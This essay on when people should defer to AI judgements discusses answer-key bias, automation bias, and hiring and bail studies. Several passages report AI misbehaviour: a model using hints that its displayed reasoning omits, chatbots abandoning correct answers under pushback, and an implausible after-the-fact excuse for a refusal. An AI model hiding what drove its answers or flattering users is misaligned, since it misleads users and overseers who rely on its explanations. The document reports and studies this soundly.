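No authority knows everything, so a layperson may have a good reason that the authority missed. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor flew off in his own plane without answering. Bocheński obeyed, not knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons for the original plan. Lange thinks AI users will often be in this position without noticing, because a system's impressive record leads them to assume it has already considered everything.

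Preemption can also trap people in bad communities. In Jennifer Lackey's example, someone raised among white supremacists chooses white supremacists as authorities and then replaces their own doubts with what those authorities believe. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't authorities if an authority must actually know more than the people who defer to it. That is correct, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell who knows more. Lange argues that AI makes escape harder because it can shape what people see and because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. The last point is too strong, since chatbots often express doubt, though a user can't easily tell whether a cautious phrase reflects a real chance of error. A prejudiced manager faces a similar problem when a model trained on his predecessors' decisions produces the same judgement as his.

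Lange's remaining objection is that deferring to an AI can leave a doctor without understanding. If she gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis, she loses good reasons without getting new ones. Even if the diagnosis is correct, she may be unable to explain it to the patient or notice when it stops being correct.

Lange proposes a total evidence view instead, on which an AI's output is a weighty reason that people add to their own. In practice, users should defer to a recognised authority unless at least one of four conditions applies:

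1. The question is outside the area in which the AI has been shown to work.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because a user who finds none of these conditions defers. In the example with 34 disagreements, the user would follow the AI in 26 and reconsider in the eight where they knew something extra. The larger difference from preemption is that the user has to keep thinking about the case to notice the exceptions. Lange hopes this will also keep doctors and lawyers from losing their skills.

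Lange concedes that few current systems would qualify as authorities. A system must be accurate, and someone must also keep checking its accuracy and give users a way to notice when a condition applies. Narrow medical imaging tools come closest to qualifying.

### Whether an ordinary user could apply the four conditions

A hospital with a statistics department could apply most of Lange's conditions, but a person alone with a chatbot would find that much harder. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) argues that chatbots pose a new problem because the ways we judge more familiar sources don't settle whether to believe a chatbot.

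The limits of a general chatbot's competence are hard to see because it answers questions about tax, rashes and divorce in the same window and in much the same tone. A tool sold for reading mammograms, by contrast, has a stated purpose, and in the United States the regulator publishes information on how developers tested such tools.

Bias is hard to see for a different reason. It usually shows only across many cases, and a rejected applicant sees only one score. A chatbot user can at least repeat Collier's experiment by changing a name or sex and asking again, but the dialect tests showed that people can easily check the wrong detail.

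If a second AI agrees with the first, that may be only weak evidence that the answer is right. For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) wanted a varied set of models, so they avoided any two whose patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more. The highest correlation among the 114 models they kept was still 0.78. This is partly because some questions are harder for every model, but models that learned from similar text may also share mistakes. If the second AI disagrees, the user has to decide which one to believe, and Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Lange asks users only to withhold or revisit their deference, which is easier, but someone with chest pain at midnight still has to decide whether to go to hospital.

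The condition about independent reasons is the one most people could use, because they know their own circumstances better than any model does. Lange suggests telling the AI about the missing consideration and asking again. This works less well with a chatbot that tends to agree with its users, since it may change its answer for a bad reason as readily as for a good one.

### When the answer key comes from past judgements

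Both preemption and Lange's default rely on evidence that the AI is usually right. Testers get that evidence by comparing its answers with a list of answers they treat as correct. If that list comes from past judgements, it can contain the same prejudice as the model.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no cases and its answer key is wrong in 100 of them. A model that has learned to copy the key perfectly will score 100%, although it is right in only 900 cases. A person who is right 94% of the time, both where the key is correct and where it is wrong, will score 85.2%. In the 900 cases with a correct key, she gets credit for 846 right answers. In the other 100, her 94 right answers are marked as mistakes, and she gets credit for the six cases in which she and the key are both wrong.

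| | Really right | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the key | 90% | 100% |
| Person with evenly spread errors | 94% | 85.2% |
| Someone who is always right | 100% | 90% |

In general, for yes-or-no questions, a judge with evenly spread errors scores

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

where *a* is how often the judge is right and *e* is how often the key is wrong. The test puts the model almost 15 points ahead of the person when it is really four points behind. If she accepts the track-record argument and defers to the model, she will make 40 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases, and each of them will improve her test score.

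Historical bias concentrates the wrong entries in particular groups. If half the cases concern men and half women, and all 100 wrong entries are suitable women whom earlier selectors turned down, the model is right about every man but only 80% of the women. The test still shows 100% for both sexes. Someone who is right 94% of the time about each sex should defer to the model about men but not about women.

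Answer keys contain many errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the answers in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Larger models matched the wrong answers more often than smaller ones did, and were less accurate on those items after people had corrected the answers. Land and Bikel found that errors also spread, because developers build new tests from old ones and copy the answers. One model that other developers use to grade chatbots' answers agreed with 78% of the wrong answers Land and Bikel had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that it learned from material close to the tests, or that its developers tuned it to do well on them.

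These errors matter less for ranking AI systems. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the keys left the order of the models unchanged, though it would have changed if errors had been somewhat more common. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of programming ability, reports that the order rarely changed even when around 15% of the test's answers were wrong, because those errors count against every model alike. This no longer holds when one competitor has learned the errors and another hasn't. For example, a hiring model trained and tested on the same managers' decisions has learned those managers' errors, which an independent assessor may not have.

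### Questions with and without an independent check

A faulty answer key can also make an AI look worse than it is. In the physics test, two questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so a key with only one answer could have marked correct work as wrong. Chandra and colleagues therefore accepted answers in any convention the agents had used. They could do this because anyone with the skill can redo the calculation under each convention, whereas there is no comparable way to find out which of two assessors judged a person's character correctly.

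| Question | How someone could check the answer without relying on past opinions |
|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | Go through each step, or have a computer do it |
| Is this lump cancer? | Take a biopsy, or follow the patient's health |
| Will this borrower repay? | Wait and see, but only for people who get a loan |
| Is this applicant suited to the job? | Measure later work, if the employer hires them and the measure is fair |
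| Does this person have a good character? | Mostly impossible, beyond asking more people |
| Should an unmarried partner count as family? | Impossible, though people can assess the arguments |

A track record can show that an AI is better than the people it learned from if its answers can be checked independently of their judgements. Where past human judgements are the only standard available, a high score shows only that the AI is good at predicting what earlier people would have said.

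To save money, developers sometimes judge an AI tool against recorded human opinions even when the correct answers could be checked. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, spent 11 months watching managers at a large health care organisation try out five AI tools. One was a breast cancer tool that had made headlines by outperforming every radiologist in a test. The managers discovered that the answer key was the opinion of a panel of radiologists who had each looked at a single mammogram. Doctors would normally confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, or with further images, examinations and follow-up appointments. The test therefore couldn't show whether the tool was good at finding cancer.

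A proper check is expensive and often incomplete. Most patients never have a biopsy, and Lebovitz and colleagues note that a clinic may assume a diagnosis was correct because the patient never came back, when she got worse and went elsewhere. Employers also struggle to check whether they were right to reject an applicant.

Developers can sometimes find better labels to train a model on if they look for them. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a model that instead learned from the X-rays of 2,877 people to predict the pain that patients reported. The researchers then used it to study differences in pain between racial and income groups. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents this as a model built to remedy health disparities. Patients' reports aren't perfect, but patients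 know better than a radiologist whether their knees hurt, so the model could learn something that the radiologists' grades left out.

For other questions, it isn't clear what the answer key records. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looked at online comments that people had labelled with emotions. For one comment, the official answer was an emotion that most of the original labellers hadn't chosen. Across the comments, individual labellers' choices generally matched the official answers poorly. A model that scored well on this test would be reproducing a consensus that few of the labellers shared.

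An AI can still be useful on a question whose answer can't be independently checked, if people use it to find reasons rather than to get a verdict. Jäger describes a "Socratic" authority, who may not know the answer but helps others understand the question by showing them new reasons and how the reasons they already had fit together. A chatbot could do this for a judge deciding whether an unmarried partner is family. The judge can assess each argument even though nobody can say how often the chatbot has been right.

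### The cost of refusing better advice

Lange also warns of the opposite mistake, rejecting a better judgement out of irrational scepticism. In the example with 100 questions, someone who ignored the AI would get 70 right instead of 90. If each question were whether a patient needs urgent surgery, 20 more patients would get the wrong answer. In the trial that gave clinicians an AI second opinion, clinicians who refused the help would have made about seven more wrong diagnoses in every 100. The physics agent cost less than $3 per problem on average, for work that typically takes a world expert up to a day. A physicist who refuses on principle to use such an agent therefore loses a lot of time for little or no gain in accuracy.

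The harm done when a doctor ignores an AI's good advice is easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary mistake, whereas if she follows bad advice, there is a record of the advice and somebody to blame. A hospital that demanded a biopsy for every scan before trusting a cancer tool could delay a useful system for years, while its doctors continued to miss tumours at the usual rate.

Even a biased AI may be better than the available alternative. A model that is right about 80% of women is worse than the assessor in the example, who is right about 94%, but better than an assessor who is right about 70%. The person the AI would replace may have learned from the same record. If St George's had scrapped its program in 1982 and gone back to its selectors, women and applicants with foreign names would have faced the people whose prejudices Franglen had copied.

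## Why people accept AI judgements, including biased ones

Lange's rule lets people defer to a reliable AI as long as they notice when something is wrong. Often they don't notice, or they notice and go along with the AI anyway. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking automation bias, and they were studying it in cockpits long before ChatGPT. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer that pointed out events they had to respond to. Sometimes the computer missed an event that the instruments clearly showed. Students with the computer responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students with only the instruments.

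Those researchers could get the right answer from the instruments, but decisions about people seldom have one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's main AI law, points out that automation bias is hard to establish when nobody knows what the unbiased outcome would have been. A manager who picks the applicant a model ranked first may have followed the ranking, or may have preferred that applicant anyway. Experimenters can get around this by giving similar groups of people different advice and comparing their choices.

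### Four answers about a Nazi children's book

*The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) describes a small test that shows how little an answer's tone reveals about its accuracy. Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, asked ChatGPT when *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book from 1938, was published. ChatGPT named Julius Streicher as the author, but Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. After she pointed this out, ChatGPT mentioned a reference to the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, and she found the entry when she checked. In a later session, ChatGPT told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it gave her a link to what it called a scholarly resource, but the link led to a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to the publisher as a martyr.

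All four answers sounded equally confident. Waddington caught the errors because she already knew the subject, and she calls such failures "visible only to the people who least need the tool". A student could easily have accepted the wrong author and bookmarked neo-Nazi propaganda. The one good answer could have made this more likely, since a student who looked up the diary entry and found it would have had a sensible reason to trust the next answer.

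These sessions come from one historian, who doesn't count how often ChatGPT answered such questions correctly. She also says AI led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known existed. Her test shows what the errors look like to a user but provides little evidence of how common they are.

### Tone, length and apparent neutrality

The tone and length of an AI's answers affect how much people trust them. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI. When the AI's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often language models were right, and that longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

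Clear, confident writing is a reasonable clue that a human writer knows the subject. Someone who can write four clear paragraphs about Goebbels's diary has usually read some of it, and a colleague who is guessing will usually hesitate. Readers judge language models by the same clues, but these don't work because a model can write equally clear and confident paragraphs whether or not the diary was in its training data.

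A chatbot also seems to have no stake in the answer. In *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), one company head said she hadn't wanted to hire an applicant whom a member of her team already knew, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who had also done well on a take-home test. She thought it very important that ChatGPT was "not biased". But people don't always see AI as the fairer judge. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites research in which employees considered AI performance reviews fairer and more accurate than those of the average manager, but also research in which job applicants considered AI screening less fair than human screening. It also cites an experiment in which recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from an AI. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, by contrast, people changed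 their answers far more often when they believed the disagreement came from an AI.

Chatbots do have leanings. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten language models whether they agreed with statements about six workplace questions. It put each statement in two mirrored versions, so that a model that agreed with everything would score as neutral, and repeated the test in 12 languages, collecting 43,200 answers in total. All ten models leaned the same way on every question. They favoured women as managers, older workers, remote work and a four-day week, and they rated people with employment gaps as just as capable as others. They also favoured AI-assisted hiring over hiring by humans alone.

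Some of these leanings may be sensible, and forced choices between "agree" and "disagree" exaggerate views that a model would qualify in conversation. But users can't see these leanings. A personnel manager who asks a chatbot whether to use AI in hiring will probably get a balanced-sounding answer from a system that leans towards yes. If the manager asks a second chatbot, it will probably lean the same way and seem to confirm the first answer.

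### Past success and the effort of checking

When a tool is usually right, checking it is seldom worth the user's time. Suppose an AI summary of a job interview contains a serious error one time in 50, and comparing a summary with the recording takes 20 minutes. A recruiter would have to spend nearly 17 hours, on average, to find one error. The recruiter has little reason to spend that time because the applicant bears the harm from an error.

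Unsurprisingly, then, recruiters skip the check. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed passes AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager. He said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to look at the full transcript, though it is available. Another uses an automated agent that approves about 15% of applicants, and she moves them on to interview "almost blindly" because they have passed. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua which suggests that a better tool can make this worse. Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel".

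### Displayed reasoning and quick apologies

Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning, which should make their answers easier to check but can also make wrong answers more persuasive. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and says that the effect often depends on the type of explanation. Explanations seem more valuable when the task is difficult.

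The displayed reasoning may also leave out what produced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic put hints into test questions and looked for cases where they changed a model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. If a model can use a hint without mentioning it, it can presumably do the same with an applicant's dialect, and a manager who reads the reasoning will see only acceptable reasons for the decision.

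Asking a chatbot to explain itself afterwards has the same weakness. In April 2026, ChatGPT refused Waddington's request for a picture of a German soldier in 1940 but made one for 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. When she asked why, it replied that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology. This is historical nonsense, but it sounds like a reason, and someone who didn't know the period might accept it.

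Users can also test an answer by disagreeing with it. A person who knows the subject will defend a correct answer and give up a wrong one, but chatbots are much more likely to give in. In a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, an early Anthropic model wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions when challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

Waddington's more recent experience was similar, although her objection was justified. In June 2025 she asked four leading models to explain good forest management, and all four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental research documents extensively. When she asked why, each reply contained an apology and the missing material but no explanation. She got an explanation only after she pressed again. In one reply, the explanation given was that the model had "defaulted to a conventional Western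 forestry framework". A newer model made the same omission in March 2026.

An apology like this can increase trust because it makes the system seem open to correction. But the correction came from Waddington, who knew what was missing. A reader who had never heard of Indigenous forestry would not have known to object and would have accepted the first answer.

### Moral advice that people don't notice following

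People usually have their own views on moral questions, so they might resist a chatbot's advice on them. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then gave 767 Americans a dilemma of this kind, and each participant read one of ChatGPT's arguments before answering. Some knew that the argument came from a chatbot, and others thought that it came from a human adviser.

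Participants' judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read, and knowing that a chatbot had written it made little difference. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. The dilemmas were imaginary, and the ChatGPT of that time was much weaker than today's, so the effect may be larger or smaller when people make real decisions with a current model. But if people don't notice that an AI has influenced them, any arrangement that relies on them to report it has a problem.

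### Recruiters who feel in control

Surati and colleagues found the same confidence among professionals. Between September and December 2025 they interviewed 22 people in the United States who hire or recruit and had used AI tools like ChatGPT in their work. Nearly all felt that the decisions were theirs. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" A recruitment director insisted that his organisation did not use AI for any real decisions in hiring, but his team used Google's Gemini to transcribe its conversations with hiring managers and turn them into interview questions and scoring guides, which needed little further work.

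The AI had therefore helped to define a good candidate before anyone compared candidates. At that stage, a recruiter has no recommendation to reject. Suppose the scoring guide gives points for "professional tone", on which language models in Törnberg's tests rated African American English much lower than standard English. A recruiter could apply the guide conscientiously to every applicant and still mark down speakers of the dialect. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" for this reason.

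The recruiter who moved applicants on almost blindly also felt in control, because "I am still the responsible one". She is responsible, but she would be just as responsible if she never looked at an application. Some recruiters had little choice about using AI. One company had made its use a corporate goal for the coming year, and another recruiter said that the company was asking for it. People in that position may accept an AI's output without particularly trusting it.

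Some of the same recruiters were very suspicious of AI when applicants used it. They treated a CV that matched the job advert too perfectly as a warning sign, and several said they now relied more on gut instinct or a sense of whether someone would fit the company's culture. Earlier research has linked judgements of cultural fit to biased hiring, so distrust of AI can bring back a prejudice the recruiters hoped AI would remove.

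The interviews can't show whether any of this changed who got a job. Only 22 of the more than 560 people the researchers approached took part, and they described their own habits. To measure the effect on decisions, we need experiments in which researchers control the advice.

### Biased advice that people copied

Employers who use AI in hiring usually have people review its recommendations. Wilson and colleagues, at the University of Washington, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. To test how well such review works, the team recruited 528 Americans online. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified men. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth applicant was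 plainly unqualified, and was included to hide the purpose of the experiment and catch inattentive participants. The CVs indicated race through names and affiliations, such as a post in an Asian student union.

The researchers simulated the AI so they could set its bias exactly. The six conditions were no advice, neutral advice, and moderate or severe bias that either matched or contradicted common stereotypes. Each participant worked through four sets of CVs, one without advice, one with neutral advice, one with moderate bias, and one with severe bias. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers took it from the three embedding models that had preferred White-associated names in their 2024 study.

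The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner. Participants count as favouring White applicants if they chose both White applicants and only one of the other two. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

| Advice | AI favoured White applicants | Participants favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
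| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

The widely reported figure of 90% comes from the conditions with severe bias. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, participants sided with a severely biased AI about 85% of the time. The results for moderate bias seem more worrying, because real systems are more likely to be moderately biased and participants reproduced that bias almost exactly. They followed the severely biased AI slightly less closely, which suggests that some of them noticed the bias.

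The AI's recommendations still influenced participants who thought poorly of them. Those who rated the advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. This analysis was exploratory. It also found that previous hiring experience made no clear difference, though most participants had little or none.

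The experiment's design made it easy to follow the AI. Anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant had to choose three of four equally good ones, and so had to favour one group. The AI's advice gave participants a way to break the tie. The experiment shows that biased advice can settle a choice between equally good applicants, which does come up in real shortlists, but not that people would pass over a clearly better applicant on an AI's advice.

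### What the bias test changed

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before they looked at any CVs, and the other half took it afterwards. This version of the test measures how strongly people associate racial groups with high or low status by timing how quickly they sort words and pictures. It takes about five minutes, and some employers use similar tests in bias training.

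The university's press article, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), states that bias dropped by 13% when people took the test first. The paper supports a weaker claim, that taking the test first shifted choices by about 13% away from racial stereotypes, mainly by increasing the preference for Black and Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs. For Asian applicants, the shift was a lower preference for them in low-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no comparison between particular groups was. The pattern also linked choices to task order and job status, whatever the AI had recommended, so it isn't evidence that the test helped anyone resist a biased AI.

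### Biased advice that people mostly ignored

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, got a very different result with professionals. Its researchers had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could pay back a loan. They then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources (HR) or banking from the two countries. Each saw 12 pairs of the earlier participants and chose one from each pair, either to "hire" for the sums or to "lend" to in the game. The professionals knew each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income and score on a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

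Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both AIs graded each applicant overall and on every characteristic they used, so participants could see the reasons for a recommendation.

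Published summaries give different impressions of how far the professionals followed the advice. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that they followed it in 55% of cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says only that they followed the fair and unfair systems equally.

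The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows that even when the AI's advice was strongest, participants chose the applicant it recommended only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random between the two applicants in each pair would have matched the advice 50% of the time, so 55% is what we would see if people followed the AI for one pair in ten and chose at random for the rest. "Largely ignored" is therefore the better summary, although the advice did have some influence. Participants were more likely to choose an applicant with a better grade from the AI, even after the researchers allowed for the characteristics on which the grade was based.

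Both AIs had that same small influence, and it was enough to affect who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, so the gender bias it reduced was against men. German participants still preferred German applicants when they used the fair AI. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italian applicants. This effect was strongest among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias without it.

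The report's summary says that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but its detailed analysis says that participants overall still preferred women, though less strongly, and that male participants switched to favouring men.

The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* concludes that the professionals it studied showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This reluctance didn't lead to better choices. Without an AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and having one didn't improve their results. If the bankers with the generic AI had always followed it, they would have earned about 120 points per loan instead of 110. The AI's advantage is probably somewhat overstated, since it had learned from the same 528 applicants.

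The professionals also had little idea of how they were using the AI. They rated the fair and generic systems as equally fair, although the researchers had told them one could lead them to discriminate. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. The recruiters' statements about being in control and trusting the AI are therefore weak evidence.

### Recruiters who improved an AI's list

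Kaya and Bogers studied real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, and contact about 23 people per job. Since 2023, an AI has first shown the recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

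The main measure is a parity ratio,

P(selected | woman) / P(selected | man)

calculated from the CVs that were online at the time. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance. At 0.70, ten men are selected for every seven women if the database contains equal numbers of each.

| How candidates were selected | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone, taking the top of its list | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
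| Recruiters searching without the AI | 0.81 |
| Recruiters using the AI's list and then searching themselves | 0.85 |

The recruiters reduced the bias in the AI's list but did not remove it. The ratio also rose with each step that required more attention. Among the AI's recommendations, it was 0.65 for candidates the recruiters only saw, 0.74 for those whose details they opened, and 0.79 for those they contacted.

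It isn't clear how they did it, because Jobindex has hidden names, photos and sex from the search results since 2021. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be aiming for variety, consciously or not. They may also be better than the AI at recognising suitable women. The AI may have learned its preference for men from the earlier period, when recruiters could still see who was a woman. If so, the historical bias remained in the AI after Jobindex hid candidates' sex from recruiters.

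The highest ratio, for recruiters who used the AI and then searched for themselves, is the least certain result. Recruiters decided for each job whether to use the AI's list, so the jobs where they used it may differ from those where they didn't. The AI's recommendations scored 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters used them and 0.70 across all jobs, which hints at such a difference. The 0.01 gap is too small to explain the whole difference between 0.81 and 0.85, but the jobs could also differ in other ways that contribute.

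The ratio also compares women with everyone in the database, including people with no relevant training. If a portal has many vacancies for electricians, a low ratio partly reflects who trained as an electrician. But this can't be the whole explanation at Jobindex, because recruiters favoured men in 85% of the 87 job categories even when the comparison was limited to CVs in the same category.

### Why the results differ

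The headline figures of 90%, 55% and 0.79 measure different things. A more useful measure is how far the advice moved people from what they would otherwise have chosen.

| | University of Washington | Joint Research Centre | Jobindex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 528 online participants | 1,411 HR and banking staff | Working recruiters |
| Task | Choose three of five, four of them equally good | Choose one from each pair of different applicants | Find about 23 people in a large database |
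| What participants gained | A flat fee | A few euros, depending on the choice | Their normal job, with feedback from candidates |
| Effect of the AI | Moved choices about 40 points when severely biased | Favourite chosen about 5 points above chance | Recruiters corrected part of its bias |

The task probably explains most of the difference between the first two. The Washington participants had no reason to prefer any of the four qualified applicants, so they had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's advice. In the European experiment, one applicant might have a degree and the other a higher income, and participants had opinions about which mattered. The researchers had asked for those opinions beforehand and showed them to participants in a table, which may have encouraged people to stick to them.

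The warning about discrimination is a less likely explanation. If it had put people off, they would probably have followed the fair AI more often than the generic one.

Stakes don't explain much either. The European participants ignored the AI even though they would have earned more by listening to it. Payment can make people try harder, but they can't learn from it whose judgement is better, and these participants got no feedback during the task that might have shown them.

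Expertise seems to help only when it fits the task. Experienced bankers know how to assess a loan application, but that doesn't teach them to guess from a stranger's age and income how much that person will pay back in a game. The bankers were still fairly confident in their choices. The Danish recruiters were doing their usual work. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per job, opened 24, and could search for other candidates when the AI's list seemed inadequate. The Washington participants had about a minute for each qualified applicant and could not look beyond the five.

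These comparisons suggest that biased advice has the most influence when the options look equally good, time is short and people have no other source of information. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so this reading of the three results is plausible but untested. If it is correct, biased advice could be a particular problem for large employers, whose recruiters often have hundreds of similar applications and little time for each.

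### Bias that remains after the AI is gone

All three studies measured choices people made while the AI's advice was available or soon after they had seen it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute used three experiments with a simulated medical task to examine what happens when the AI is taken away. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease, based on which colour of cell was more common. Some received suggestions from an AI that systematically misclassified one kind of sample.

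People with the AI made more errors on those samples than people without it, even though they could have applied the rule themselves. They kept making the same errors when they continued without the AI, so they had evidently learned from its suggestions, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

The disease was imaginary, the participants were not doctors, and the test without the AI followed almost immediately, so nobody knows how long such an effect would last in a hospital. The effect could still matter to an employer that switches off its screening software after discovering a bias in it. The recruiters who take over may have spent years looking at the software's shortlists, and their idea of a good applicant may partly come from them.

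## What makes human review of AI critical

In the experiments on biased hiring advice, a person always made the final choice. The University of Washington's participants still mostly copied a severely biased AI, while the Joint Research Centre's professionals mostly ignored their AI's advice but chose no better. A final human decision is therefore not much of a safeguard by itself. Review is critical only if the reviewer can find out that an output is wrong and change the result.

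### What a person can add

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher whose student keeps doing badly in exams. The teacher talks to the student, learns that they are looking after siblings or have a learning disability, and gives them more time or a different kind of assessment. A model given only the student's marks would have predicted more bad marks, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the teacher's response to empathy. It may matter more that the teacher asked. A chatbot could ask too, though a student might tell a teacher things they wouldn't type into a form.

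A person can also decide that the standard itself is wrong, for instance that a medical school should give credit for years spent caring for a relative. A language model could suggest the change, but someone with authority over admissions has to adopt it and defend it to the applicants who lose out. That person is unlikely to do so if their job is only to check scores against the existing standard.

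The other argument for a human reviewer is accountability. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system has no legal personality and so can't be liable. But holding a doctor responsible for an AI's diagnosis is fair only if the doctor had a real chance to spot the mistake. The Parliament Magazine recounts how a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, after driving itself for just under 20 minutes. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, which was running the test. But the operator, whose phone had been streaming a television programme, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

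### Bail judges and the case against reviewers

The case for critical human review assumes that the reviewer's judgement improves on the model's. But reviewers may have the same prejudices as the people whose decisions the model learned from, and they are harder to audit. An auditor can test a model for bias by giving it the same application twice with only the name changed, but a manager will notice the repetition.

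Much of the support for this objection came from research on bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied New York City judges who decided whether people waited for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, the judges were supposed to consider only whether the person would come back to court, and the researchers trained a model on past cases to predict this. They couldn't simply compare the model's choices with the judges', because nobody knows whether the people in jail would have come back. Their solution relied partly on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, had the model pick some of them to jail until the number jailed matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results.

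In one simulation, the model cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. A second model, which only predicted the judges' usual decisions, also did better than the judges. What the judges noticed in the courtroom that wasn't in the file seems to have made their decisions worse on the whole.

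*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) studied judges who had an algorithm's advice. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to striking details. In Kentucky, Alex Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar White defendant.

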